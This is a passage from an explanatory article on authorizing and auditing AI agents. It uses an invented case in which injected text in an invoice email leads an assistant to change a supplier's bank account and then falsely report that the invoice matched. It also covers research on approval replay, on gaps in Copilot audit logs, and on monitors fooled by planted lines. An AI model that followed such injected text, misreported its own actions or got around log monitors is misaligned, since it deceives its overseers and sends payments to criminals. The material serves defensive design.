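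In a May 2026 test, Graeber had an agent email an outside executive on behalf of a user, with the subject "Here is your invoice" (*Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*). The mail log recorded both the agent and the user. The agent could do only what both its own permissions and the user's roles allowed.

Graeber needed three logs to reconstruct what happened. The mail log recorded a Microsoft IP address, while the API call log and the sign-in log both recorded the sender's real one. The sign-in log also included the agent's name, but no field recorded that the agent was acting for a user, so he inferred this from two values together. A fourth log recorded the user's consent, about 20 minutes before the email. That consent covered the blueprint, which several agents can share, and did not specify any task.

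The entries he reproduces prove that the agent sent the email with authority the user had granted. They do not contain the user's request, so they cannot show whether the user wanted the email sent.

### Permitted but not requested

Injected text changes what the agent does with the permissions it already has, as the user at Tymshare did with the compiler. Every call can therefore pass its permission check, and an analyst who searches the access log for failed logins and refused requests will find nothing wrong.

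The investigator has to determine separately whether each call was *permitted* and whether it was *intended*. A call is permitted if the credential's permissions and the rules in force allowed it. It is intended if it falls within what the principal asked for and was entitled to ask for.

| Call in the invented run | Permitted? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 5530 | Yes | Yes, the clerk named it |
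| Look up supplier V-2207 | Yes | Yes, the check requires it |
| Change V-2207's bank account | Yes | No, the clerk asked only for a check and a report |

To judge whether an action was intended, it is more useful to ask whether the task needed it than whether the request mentioned it. The clerk asked for a comparison with the supplier's record, but a shorter request, such as "Is 5530 ready?", would have called for the same supplier lookup without mentioning it. The check did not need the change to the bank account, and the change spoiled the check because the invoice and the record then matched.

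A vague request is harder to judge. Suppose the clerk had written, "Process invoice 5530 and fix anything that's out of date." That wording covers a change of bank details, but company procedure requires a phone call before anyone requests such a change. Without the call, the clerk had no authority to request it, and so could not delegate that authority to the agent. The action was still not intended in the sense defined above, but an investigator would need the company's procedures as well as the log to establish that.

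Software cannot reliably make this judgement from the wording of a request, but it can forbid some unintended actions by giving each task only the permissions it needs. If the finance system has a "check invoice" button that issues the read-only token above, the hidden paragraph leads to a refused call, which an access log records. This works for routine tasks that a company can define beforehand. An open-ended request needs broader permissions, which can again allow actions that nobody intended.

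### Frameworks that check the tool but not the values

An agent that has permission to use a tool can usually use it on anything. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three products for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The review looked for any check on the values in a tool call, such as the account or the amount, after the model generates the call and before the tool runs.

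LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools an agent can use, but none has a default check that blocks a call because of its values. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with whatever the model supplied. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the company has approved the account. Stripe's toolkit also lets developers restrict the key's permissions, but within those limits the public code passes on, unchanged, the amounts and customers the model supplies.

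To demonstrate the gap, he gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a checker he designed, which refused it because the account was not on a list of verified ones. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could learn from each refusal.

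Developers can add such checks to any of the three products, so the audit describes their defaults rather than a flaw in the usual sense. Mellafe Zuvic is a single independent researcher testing his own remedy, and he used only ten legitimate calls to check whether it wrongly blocked any. His main finding is easy to verify, though, because it concerns public code at fixed versions.

A list of verified accounts is hard to apply to the invented assistant, because its tool exists to enter new account numbers. The company could have clerks add a number to the list after phoning the supplier, and have the harness reject any number not on it. Entries must never come from the model's output, because an assistant that could add "verified" accounts would be approving its own changes.

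### What an authorization decision must record

Suppose the invented company has since added a rule that a second person must phone the supplier and approve each change of bank details. A usable record of one such decision would look like this:

```
decision: D-0613                  time: 2026-09-28T10:41:50Z
run: ap-0928-012                  agent: ap-assistant
acting_for: clerk-02              account_used: svc-ap
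action: update_vendor_bank_details, vendor V-3310,
        account 00006158
rule: bank-change, version 2
inputs: account_before 00002290; new number found in
        message 88951 only; supplier phoned by clerk-05
result: allowed
approver: clerk-05                shown: stored copy A-1180
expires: 2026-09-28T11:41:50Z     uses_allowed: 1
```

The *rule* needs a version number because companies change their rules, and a reviewer has to judge an action by the version in force at the time. The *inputs* are the facts the rule relied on. They matter because a sound rule can produce a bad decision from a wrong fact. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* by mislabelling tools that change data as read-only. With the wrong labels, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action, compared with none when the labels were correct. A record of only the rule and the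 result would not have shown that the labels were wrong.

The *approver* field is of little use without a copy of what the approver saw. The *expiry* time stops anyone from using an approval after circumstances have changed, and the *number of uses* limits how many times the agent can use it. The harness should log each use as a separate entry referring to D-0613, so that nobody has to edit the original decision to keep count.

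In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) require a recorded decision before an agent's action can be carried out. The component that holds the credential carries out the action only after looking up that decision and checking it against the current item, the policy version and the steps the agent has taken. They tested the design on synthetic plans and on 271,035 recorded traces, but not in live use.

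### One approval, several executions

The limit on uses addresses a failure that Xu and colleagues call *semantic replay*. Suppose a user approves a transfer of $500, and the system issues a token that works only once. The transfer goes through, but the agent never receives the confirmation, so it treats the transfer as failed and requests it again. Because the first token has been used, the system issues a second one for the same approval. The money is then sent twice, even though both single-use tokens worked as designed.

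The researchers tested how often agents repeat a request by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a hand-over to another agent. A company therefore cannot rely on the model to stop, although the figures don't measure how often agents repeat requests in ordinary work, because every run included one of these problems. When a system tracked only the tokens, it issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests.

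The remedy is to track the approval itself, in permanent storage outside the prompt:

1. The system creates one record for each combination of action and approval, with the number of permitted uses.
2. Before the call, it marks a use as taken and assigns it a fixed label, an *idempotency key*.
3. The harness sends the key with the call. If the receiving system has seen the key before, it returns the earlier result without repeating the action.
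4. When a receipt arrives with the same key, the system marks the use as complete.

In tests that included 12,000 forced crashes, this prevented every duplicate. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored count, not from a special kind of token. But if the receiving system ignores the key, the harness cannot distinguish a lost confirmation from a failed transfer, and a retry may duplicate the payment.

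The harness, not the model, should also choose the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) left this choice to the model and added a second key as a distraction. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key's label was "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was "Candidate recovery key". The larger Sol and Terra models reused the correct key every time.

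Replaying a call can be harmless for the invented assistant, since entering the same account number twice changes nothing. But if the supplier changes banks between the two calls, the replay restores the old account number. The decision record includes an expiry time to reduce this risk.

### Whether human approval settles the matter

A person's approval covers only what they understood, which can differ from what the agent does for several reasons. A review therefore shouldn't end at the approval, even though someone with the authority to decide looked at the action and accepted responsibility for it. Many products rely on human approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that pause to ask a person.

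If the model writes the summary shown to the approver, hostile text that has steered the model can make the summary misleading too. For example, "Update supplier record to match latest invoice" accurately describes a fraudulent change without revealing the fraud. The harness can avoid this by building the approval screen from the actual arguments and showing where each came from. Even then, a clerk who sees the exact new number, marked "found only in an outside email", cannot tell whether it belongs to the supplier. The phone call establishes that, so the decision record lists the call as an input.

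People may also approve requests out of habit. NIST compares agents that constantly ask for approval to a known attack in which criminals send repeated login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but the post includes no measurements of people supervising agents. Agents could ask less often, for instance by having the user approve a whole plan at the start. But each approval would then cover more, and a plan written before the agent reads the invoice cannot include actions the invoice leads it to take. For the invented company, it would make more sense to let the assistant read without asking and require approval only for changes to bank details.

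Finally, the software may fail to carry out a decision to approve or reject an action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed each of 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Four workflows performed the action after the rejection. Three never checked the answer, and the fourth followed its rejection path but then set the status to "Approved".

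The same study found the opposite fault in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. After a pause, it failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, although it had saved the approvals. In another framework, Agno, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. A second payment then used up the reserve, and the transfer still went ahead in all four trials.

The models themselves did better, and three of them never took the rejected action in 300 trials that ended in a rejection. Deng and colleagues chose their cases to expose faults, so the counts do not indicate how common these faults are in business systems. But they show that a log entry reading "rejected" does not prove that the action was blocked, so a reviewer has to compare each decision with the record in the system that the agent was trying to change.

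### Reviewing a single action

An authorization review after an event applies both questions, permitted and intended, to one action. The answers point to different repairs:

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | Nothing to repair | Reverse the action, find the cause and narrow the permission |
| **Refused** | Widen the permission, or explain the rule to the user | Find the text or fault that prompted the attempt |

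The invented change of bank details belongs in the upper right cell. Configuration cfg-118 gave the assistant the tool and required no approval, so the harness applied its rules correctly. The clerk's request was legitimate. The mistake was the decision on 31 August to let the assistant change bank accounts without any check that a clerk had phoned. The configuration record lists the people who made that decision.

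### Reviewing permissions periodically

The other form of review happens at regular intervals, whether or not there has been an incident. Someone compares the permissions an agent has with the ones it has used and decides which are still justified. NIST describes an old problem in managing people's accounts, which is that they accumulate access they don't need. It expects agents to make this worse because they work faster and may try unexpected routes to a goal.

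Suppose the invented company, which has 1,240 suppliers, reviews the assistant 90 days after adding the approval rule. In that time, the assistant has completed 1,800 runs, about 30 each working day. The company has also given it one more tool, which puts a supplier's payments on hold.

| Permission | Use in 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open any invoice in the mailbox | 1,800 runs, none involving an invoice over a year old | Limit to the past year |
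| Read any supplier's record | 410 of 1,240 suppliers | Keep |
| Change a supplier's bank account | 9 requests, of which clerks approved 7 | Remove |
| Change anything else in a supplier's record | None | Remove |
| Put a supplier's payments on hold | Once | Keep |

The service account always had the fourth permission, which let it edit names, addresses and tax numbers, but no tool used it, so removing it would not affect any tool.

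The assistant never looked up 830 of the suppliers, but any of them could send an invoice tomorrow, so the reviewer keeps its permission to look up every supplier. Before limiting access to old invoices, the reviewer asks the finance lead whether the annual audit needs them, because a 90-day count can miss work that happens once a year.

The assistant must keep its permission to hold a supplier's payments, even though it used it in only one of 1,800 runs. A clerk had phoned a supplier about a notice of new bank details and learned that the notice was false. An hour before the weekly payments were due to go out, the clerk told the assistant to hold that supplier's payments. The company needs this permission rarely but urgently, and a mistaken hold only delays a payment.

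The case for letting the assistant change bank accounts is weaker, although it used that permission nine times as often as the hold. The recorded reason for granting it was to save clerks from retyping. Seven approved changes at two minutes each saved 14 minutes in a quarter, and someone has to phone the supplier anyway. One wrong change could send a supplier's entire payment to a criminal. A rule that automatically removed any permission used fewer than five times would have kept this one and removed the hold.

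Use counts can also include an attacker's actions. If the review had covered 14 September, the fraudulent change would have counted as evidence that the assistant needed the permission. The reviewer should count only uses that fell within a clerk's request, so the request and the tool call must be in the same record. The company also has to keep a dated history of the permissions it granted because, as Goli notes, a policy of minimal permissions does not prove that the agent had only those permissions on the day of an incident.

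## Whether the log can be trusted

An authorization review can be no better than the log it relies on, and a reliable log needs three separate properties:

- *Completeness*: every event within the log's scope has an entry, with all its fields filled in.
- *Integrity*: nobody has altered, removed or reordered an entry since it entered the log.
- *Truth*: each entry was correct at the moment of writing.

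A log can have any one of these and lack the other two. Each row below describes a different hypothetical log of the accounts-payable run.

| Log of the invented run | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A database table has entries for all twelve events. The harness named the wrong clerk in each, and an administrator later overwrote the new account number. | Completeness | Integrity and truth |
| A locked store holds every entry exactly as the harness wrote it. The harness did not log what the assistant read, and its clock was a day slow. | Integrity | Completeness and truth |
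| A text file has correct entries for the tool calls but none for the clerk's request. Someone later deleted the line about the bank account. | Truth | Completeness and integrity |

A supplier who advertises an "immutable" log is promising only integrity. The best-documented failures in the logs of AI products concern completeness.

### The Copilot summaries that left no file name

Microsoft states that its system automatically creates an audit record when a user interacts with Copilot, and that the record includes references to the files Copilot accessed. The record leaves out the conversation itself. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was trying to trigger audit entries to test a feature his company was developing when he noticed that some of the file references were missing.

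Korman then found that he could cause the gap at will, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. If he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot did so, but the log did not show that it had opened the file. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this method to read company documents unnoticed.

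Accounts differ on what remained in the log. Korman calls the log empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Copilot's audit event was recorded without the file's name. Such an entry could mislead an investigator more than a missing one, because it looks like a complete record of Copilot answering a question without opening a file.

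Korman does not give a cause, but the behaviour suggests that the log took its list of files from the links in Copilot's answer, not from the step in which Copilot retrieved them. If so, the log depended on how Copilot worded its reply. An injected instruction can change that wording just as a user's request can, so hostile text might also have been able to keep the file name out of the log, though nobody has reported such an attack.

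Korman reported the flaw immediately. By 10 July the behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still showed its staff trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish his findings on 18 August. It declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft first said this was because customers did not have to install anything, but heise online points out that it had promised a year earlier to issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even in such cases. Microsoft later said it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman accepts that this is consistent with the policy, though he disagrees with the policy.

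On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to notify customers. Notice would have been useful even though the fix was automatic, because the fix could not restore the missing file names. A customer who did not know of the gap would take the absence of an entry before 18 August 2025 as evidence that nobody had read the file through Copilot, when it is inconclusive.

The gap may have lasted more than a year. Michael Bargury, a founder of the AI security company Zenity, had pointed it out at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online. Korman learned of that talk only after publishing his own account.

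Most of the published detail about the flaw comes from Korman. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* lists his post as its only report and words its summary cautiously. Bargury's earlier talk and Microsoft's decision to rate and fix the flaw support his account. Office 365 for IT Pros independently tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record named the files. That test, one request on one system, shows that the original method had stopped working, but other wordings could still produce incomplete entries.

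### Four unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

The second case concerns changes to agents themselves. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events that it logs. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog compared that list with the log. They created a test agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that after 30 minutes the log held only two kinds of entry, one for the creation of the agent and one for general calls to the service. The researchers waited 24 hours in case other entries were late, but none arrived. Four kinds of documented change were missing:

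| Unlogged change | What an attacker could have done unseen |
|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Removed the sign-in requirement, so that anyone could use the agent |
| Application Insights settings | Switched off detailed logging, including the logging of conversations |
| Sharing | Given the agent to colleagues who should not have it |
| Publishing | Put a changed version into use |

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off conversation logging, published the result, and then questioned the agent from outside the company as an anonymous visitor. The company would have had no record of the changes. It would also have had no record of the conversations that exposed its data, because logging was off and Microsoft's standard record of Copilot conversations covers only signed-in users. Knowles presents this as a possibility and reports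 no case in which it happened.

Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed in mid-October that all four events appeared. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that it was working as intended and changed the documentation to match.

On 13 November, Datadog reported that two of the four events, those for authentication and Application Insights, were missing again. Microsoft announced another fix for mid-January. When Datadog tested on 16 January, one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers could not replicate the problem. The disagreement was still unresolved in Knowles's account, published on 10 March.

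Microsoft reproduced the original gap, so there is little doubt about it. The claim that two events became unreliable again rests on Datadog's own tests, and Datadog sells alerts based on these events. A forum post may explain why Microsoft and Datadog disagree. In February 2026, the user sachinajjaplar (2026) reported in *Copilot Studio Auditing* that changing a test agent's authentication had produced an entry for a changed icon. If the same thing happened in Datadog's tests, Microsoft's engineers could have found an entry for every change while Datadog found none with the right name. This explanation is speculation from one person's test, but an entry with the wrong event name can look like a missing one to anyone who searches by name.

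Intermittent logging is a particular problem for alerts. Knowles recommends that security teams search for the same two events to catch tampering with agents. An alert that depends on an event that is logged only intermittently will sometimes fail to fire, and the security team will get no notice of the failure.

### How to test a log's coverage

Korman and Datadog both discovered their gaps by doing something and then looking for the entry. A company can do the same deliberately, before it needs the log for an investigation:

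1. List the events that should appear. The supplier's documentation is a start, and the company adds whatever else its investigators would need.
2. Perform each action on a test agent, noting the time, the account and the exact wording of any request.
3. Wait until late entries have had time to arrive. Datadog allowed 24 hours.
4. Compare the notes with the log, one action at a time.
5. Repeat the test regularly, and after every update to the agent or the log.

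In the fourth step, an action passes if the log has an entry with the right event name, person and object. Counting entries is not enough, because a single action in Copilot Studio can produce several. An authentication change fails if the log records it as an icon change.

The requests in the second step should vary in wording, since asking Copilot not to provide a link was enough to cause the gap in its log. The gap also appeared by chance without such a request, so each wording should be tried more than once. The company should also test each place where staff can use the agent. Sayali-MSFT (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that one table of Copilot Studio transcripts covers web and test chats but not conversations in Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company that tested only in the test window would wrongly conclude that it had transcripts of everything.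 The tests should also cover refused calls and any setting that turns logging off.

The list goes out of date. Microsoft has since told customers that it was adding events for agent management, and each new event needs its own test.

A single passed test is weak evidence that the log records an event every time. If the log misses an event in 10% of cases, one test will still pass nine times out of ten. The chance that *n* tests all pass is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. A company that runs 30 tests without a miss can therefore rule out a failure rate of 10% with reasonable confidence, but not one of 5%. Running that many tests is practical if a script performs them, and most worthwhile for the few events that matter most, such as a change to permissions.

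Tests check a sample of the log's behaviour on artificial runs. To check the log on real runs, a company can compare it with another system's log. The finance system in the invented company numbers every change it makes, so a nightly program could check that each change by the svc-ap account has a matching entry in the harness's log. If a change has no match, either the harness failed to log it or someone used the account's key outside the harness, and both need attention. The comparison works for any action that a second system records independently, which includes most changes but not every read.

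Neither method will find a route that nobody thought to test. Shah and Kathrotia list several ways an attacker who controls what an agent reads might cause gaps in the log, such as steering the agent towards a channel the harness does not log, overflowing the log's buffer or flooding the harness with events. They regard unlogged channels and flooding as unsolved. The harness can partly protect against gaps by refusing any change that it cannot log first. If the log failed, the agent would then be unable to make changes, which is acceptable for an assistant that can edit bank accounts but perhaps not for one that sorts mail into folders.

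### How a hash chain reveals changes

The company must be able to show that nobody has changed a log entry since it was written. The usual technique is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, is a founding work on this technique.

Here are three events from the invented run as a chain. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

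```
entry A   clerk-04 asks for a check of invoice 5530
          previous: 0000          hash: 7c1e

entry B   V-2207 account changed to 00009036
          previous: 7c1e          hash: a94b

entry C   reply sent: "ready for approval"
          previous: a94b          hash: 3f60
```

Each hash covers the entry's text together with its "previous" value. Suppose an administrator wants to hide the change and edits entry B so that it shows the old account number:

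1. Anyone who recomputes B's hash now gets 58d2, which does not match the a94b stored with it.
2. The administrator replaces a94b with 58d2. Entry C still gives a94b as its previous hash, so the break has moved to C.
3. The administrator corrects that value too. This changes C's text, so its hash changes from 3f60 to c107.

The chain is consistent again, so the edit can't be detected from the chain alone. But anyone who noted the final hash, 3f60, before the edit can see that the log has changed. The chain reduces the problem of protecting a whole log to protecting one short value.

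Removing entry B breaks the chain, because C then points to a hash that no entry has. But an attacker can cut entries off the end of the log without breaking it, since A and B still form a valid chain without C. A saved copy of the final hash reveals the loss.

Checking a chain means reading all of it, which is awkward if an outsider should see only one entry. A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the log computes one hash from the hashes of entries 1 and 2, another from those of entries 3 and 4, and then combines the two into a final hash, the *root*. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The verifier computes the root from these and compares it with a trusted copy of the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof needs 7 hashes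 for 100 entries and 20 for a million. The invented company could then show a supplier the entry about that supplier's bank account without revealing any other supplier's. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed tree structures for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009).

### Copies the operator cannot change

Neither a chain nor a tree protects a log from someone who controls the whole store, because that person can rewrite the entries and recompute every hash. The remedy is *anchoring*, which means regularly placing the latest hash or root somewhere the operator cannot alter it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several ways to do this:

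| Where the hash goes | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|
| Nowhere outside | The log's operator |
| A signed summary file, as in Amazon's CloudTrail | Whoever holds the signing key |
| A transparency log, a public record to which entries can only be added | The operator of that log |
| A timestamping authority, which signs the hash with a date | The authority |
| A public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain | That the ledger stays available and its entries stay final |

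All but the last of these options require the parties to a dispute to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This requirement matters when dealings between two companies' agents go wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built the blockchain option, consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit.

*Write-once storage* accepts new data but blocks changes and deletions, usually until a set date. It prevents tampering, which a hash chain can only reveal. The protection depends on who can move that date earlier or close the account, so the people who run the agent should not have either power. The two techniques work well together. Suppose the invented company writes its log to a store that its IT administrators cannot reconfigure, and sends the day's final hash to its outside auditor each evening. An administrator would then need the auditor's help to rewrite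 an earlier day unnoticed.

Both protect only what has already reached them. Bindschaedler and colleagues, following Schneier and Kelsey, accept that nobody can trust new entries once an attacker fully controls the computer that writes the log. Frequent anchoring shortens the period in which the attacker could also rewrite recent entries.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these techniques in a working system for agents. For every action, their recorder stores what the model proposed, the guardrail results, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent used, the software versions and the identity of any agent that delegated the task. The recorder encrypts this content and stores it separately from a short record containing its hash. The short records form a chain. After every 100 records, the recorder builds a Merkle tree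 and publishes its root on a public blockchain, without any content from the events.

Each event has its own decryption key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can check those three against the blockchain. But the recorder derives the keys for a batch from a single batch key. If a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, whoever receives it can read the whole batch.

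To test the recorder, the researchers generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last entry. They tried four kinds of tampering. In the fourth, a *fork*, someone keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows each to different people.

| Tampering | No hash chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
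| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry, one position in ten, because no later entry could expose them. The Merkle tree caught those changes because it had already fixed the hash of every entry in the finished batch. A fork consists of two valid logs, so only comparison with an outside copy can reveal it. There were no false alarms.

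These percentages confirm that the software does what the mathematics predicts. The researchers chose the attacks and ran each test once on artificial data, so the results do not measure resistance to an inventive attacker. They also replayed five real runs of a programming agent, totaling 38 events, but only to measure speed. They did not compare the system with any of the cheaper forms of anchoring.

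The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. A tool call that reads a file or contacts a server usually takes far longer than that. Using measured usage and assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

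Batches of 100 entries suit a busy agent, since at one event per second a new anchor follows every 100 seconds. The invented assistant makes about 30 runs of twelve entries each eight-hour working day, or 360 entries, so a batch would take more than two hours to fill. Until it was full, someone who controls the store could rewrite it without contradicting any anchor. A company with a quiet agent should therefore close batches at fixed intervals, such as every ten minutes. Storage would hardly be a concern, as 360 entries of 512 bytes come to less than 200 kilobytes a day, not counting the full texts.

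The system does not guarantee that the log is complete, and its designers do not include this among their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the chain shows no break. A Copilot log built this way would have contained an intact, anchored entry with no file name. The designers suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that an outsider could confirm that nobody had disabled the recorder. They have not built this, and actions could still bypass the recorder in other ways.

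An anchored hash also cannot restore lost content. If the company loses the encrypted store and has no copy, the blockchain proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

### Entries that were wrong from the start

A log entry can be false even if no one has altered it. A hash chain would not catch this kind of error, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded. Microsoft's *Prevent/Fix Audit log property generated from Default Data Loss Prevention Policy* (2025), a notice to customers, describes an example. Microsoft's automated systems had created a default policy to protect sensitive Copilot prompts, but some customers' audit logs named a Microsoft engineer as its creator. To those customers, it looked as if an outsider had been changing security settings. Microsoft blamed a formatting fault in its log software, stated that no engineer had accessed customers'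 data, and scheduled a correction for January 2026.

When ordinary code writes a false entry, it usually makes the same mistake every time, so customers could reinterpret the affected entries once Microsoft had explained the fault. A language model's mistakes depend on its prompt, which for an internal agent may include text from an attacker. The model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record and append it to a store that the agent cannot modify.

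In the invented run, the assistant's only account of its work was its reply to the clerk that the invoice matched the supplier's record. If the company had asked the assistant to keep its own log, the hidden paragraph could have caused the assistant to omit the bank change there too.

The recorded tool call is better evidence than the model's explanation because the harness executed it. The call contained supplier V-2207 and account 00009036, and the finance system would have received a different account number if the call had contained one. A model's explanation has no comparable link to what happened. The model could have written "updated the record as the clerk requested" beside the same call, and the run would have continued in the same way.

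Asking the model later about its motives is no more reliable. It has no private memory of the earlier computation, so it generates an answer from the old transcript, much as a different model could. If the transcript includes the hostile paragraph, that paragraph can influence the answer too.

The log can still contain the explanation, provided it is clear what the entry establishes. "The model gave this reason" may be a true entry even if the reason is wrong. The same caution applies to other fields:

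| Part of the log | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call and arguments | The harness, from the call it executed | The harness sent this call |
| Tool result | The harness, copying the tool's reply | The tool returned this text, which may be wrong |
| Change number and new account | The finance system's own log | A second system recorded the change |
| "Supplier phoned" | The clerk who approved the change | The clerk stated this |
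| Explanation or reasoning | The model | The model generated this text |

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's reasoning from their recorder. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid a customer to store it. Those are good reasons to keep the reasoning out of a record meant for disputes between companies. A company that keeps the reasoning as a lead for its own investigators can store it separately and label it as model output.

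When a model checks or labels an agent's work, the result is still a model's judgment, even though the harness records it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the prompt and output of each check, so that an auditor can examine the judgment instead of relying on a log entry that says "passed".

### Missing approvals and false history

A company that reviews its logs by program also risks having the program draw a false conclusion from correct entries. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) shows how this can happen. To test how much a monitor could determine from the records alone, the researchers took recorded runs from published safety tests of agents and replayed them through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules. A typical rule was that an irreversible action requires an earlier approval.

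The records rarely contained what the rules needed:

| Collection | What it contains | Records with an explicit approval | Real timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt-injection attacks and ordinary tasks | 0 of 6,899 | None |
| STAC | Attacks assembled from calls that look harmless one by one | 6 of 483 | None |
| R-Judge | Safe and unsafe agent behaviour | 2 of 571 | None |

Without approvals, every risky action breaks a rule that requires one, whether the action is legitimate or not. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In banking tasks it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve paying someone. Rules with time limits, such as one that accepts only approvals from the past day, could not work because the records gave the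 order of events but not their times.

These are research collections, so the counts do not measure how often companies' own logs lack approvals. The reason approvals are missing also differs between collections. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody had a chance to approve anything and the records left no approvals out. In τ-bench, by comparison, agents must ask a simulated customer before changing a booking or an order. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs of this test and found that the customer gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of them.

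A missing approval can therefore mean that the harness failed to record one, that nobody gave one, or that the system never asked for one. A log should distinguish these cases. In the invented run, the entry "approval: none required" shows that the system had no need to ask, whereas a blank field could mean any of the three.

The study also reports errors in how its own program read the records. The program identified approvals and risky actions by words in tool names, and at first it counted parts of unrelated Slack tool names as acknowledgements. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the share of AgentDojo attacks detected from 61.6% to 70.1%. A company can avoid this guesswork by having the harness record the type of action when each call is made.

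Kekatos and colleagues then tried a more precise rule for the banking tasks, which flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the simple payment rule it replaced, this rule reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The program identified account data by its format, and the text of a run includes whatever outsiders have written, so a single planted line could make an attacker's account look familiar. Planting such a line removed the flag from 94% of the flagged banking runs. With a similar rule for email recipients, it removed the flag from 99% of the flagged office runs.

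The log would contain the planted line, correctly recorded and unaltered, but the program wrongly concluded that the bank had supplied it. The researchers fixed this by accepting a recipient as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked against the corrected rule, which flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The corrected rule would not stop an attacker who had taken over the system that answers the lookups.

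The harness has the information for this correction if it links each result to the call that produced it, as the "answers_entry" field does in the invented log. The correction follows the same principle as basing a trust label on where a text arrived instead of on claims the text contains about itself. The flawed and corrected rules gave identical results on runs without a planted line, so a company that tests its log-reviewing software only on such runs could not tell which rule the software uses.

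## Investigating an incident from the record

When an agent has done harm, someone has to turn its log entries into an account of what happened. A complete *reconstruction* has three parts:

- a *timeline*, which puts the events in order and gives the record that supports each one
- a *causal account*, which explains which inputs, permissions and faults led to the harm
- a *bounded statement* of what the incident affected, which also names the records and dates that the investigators searched

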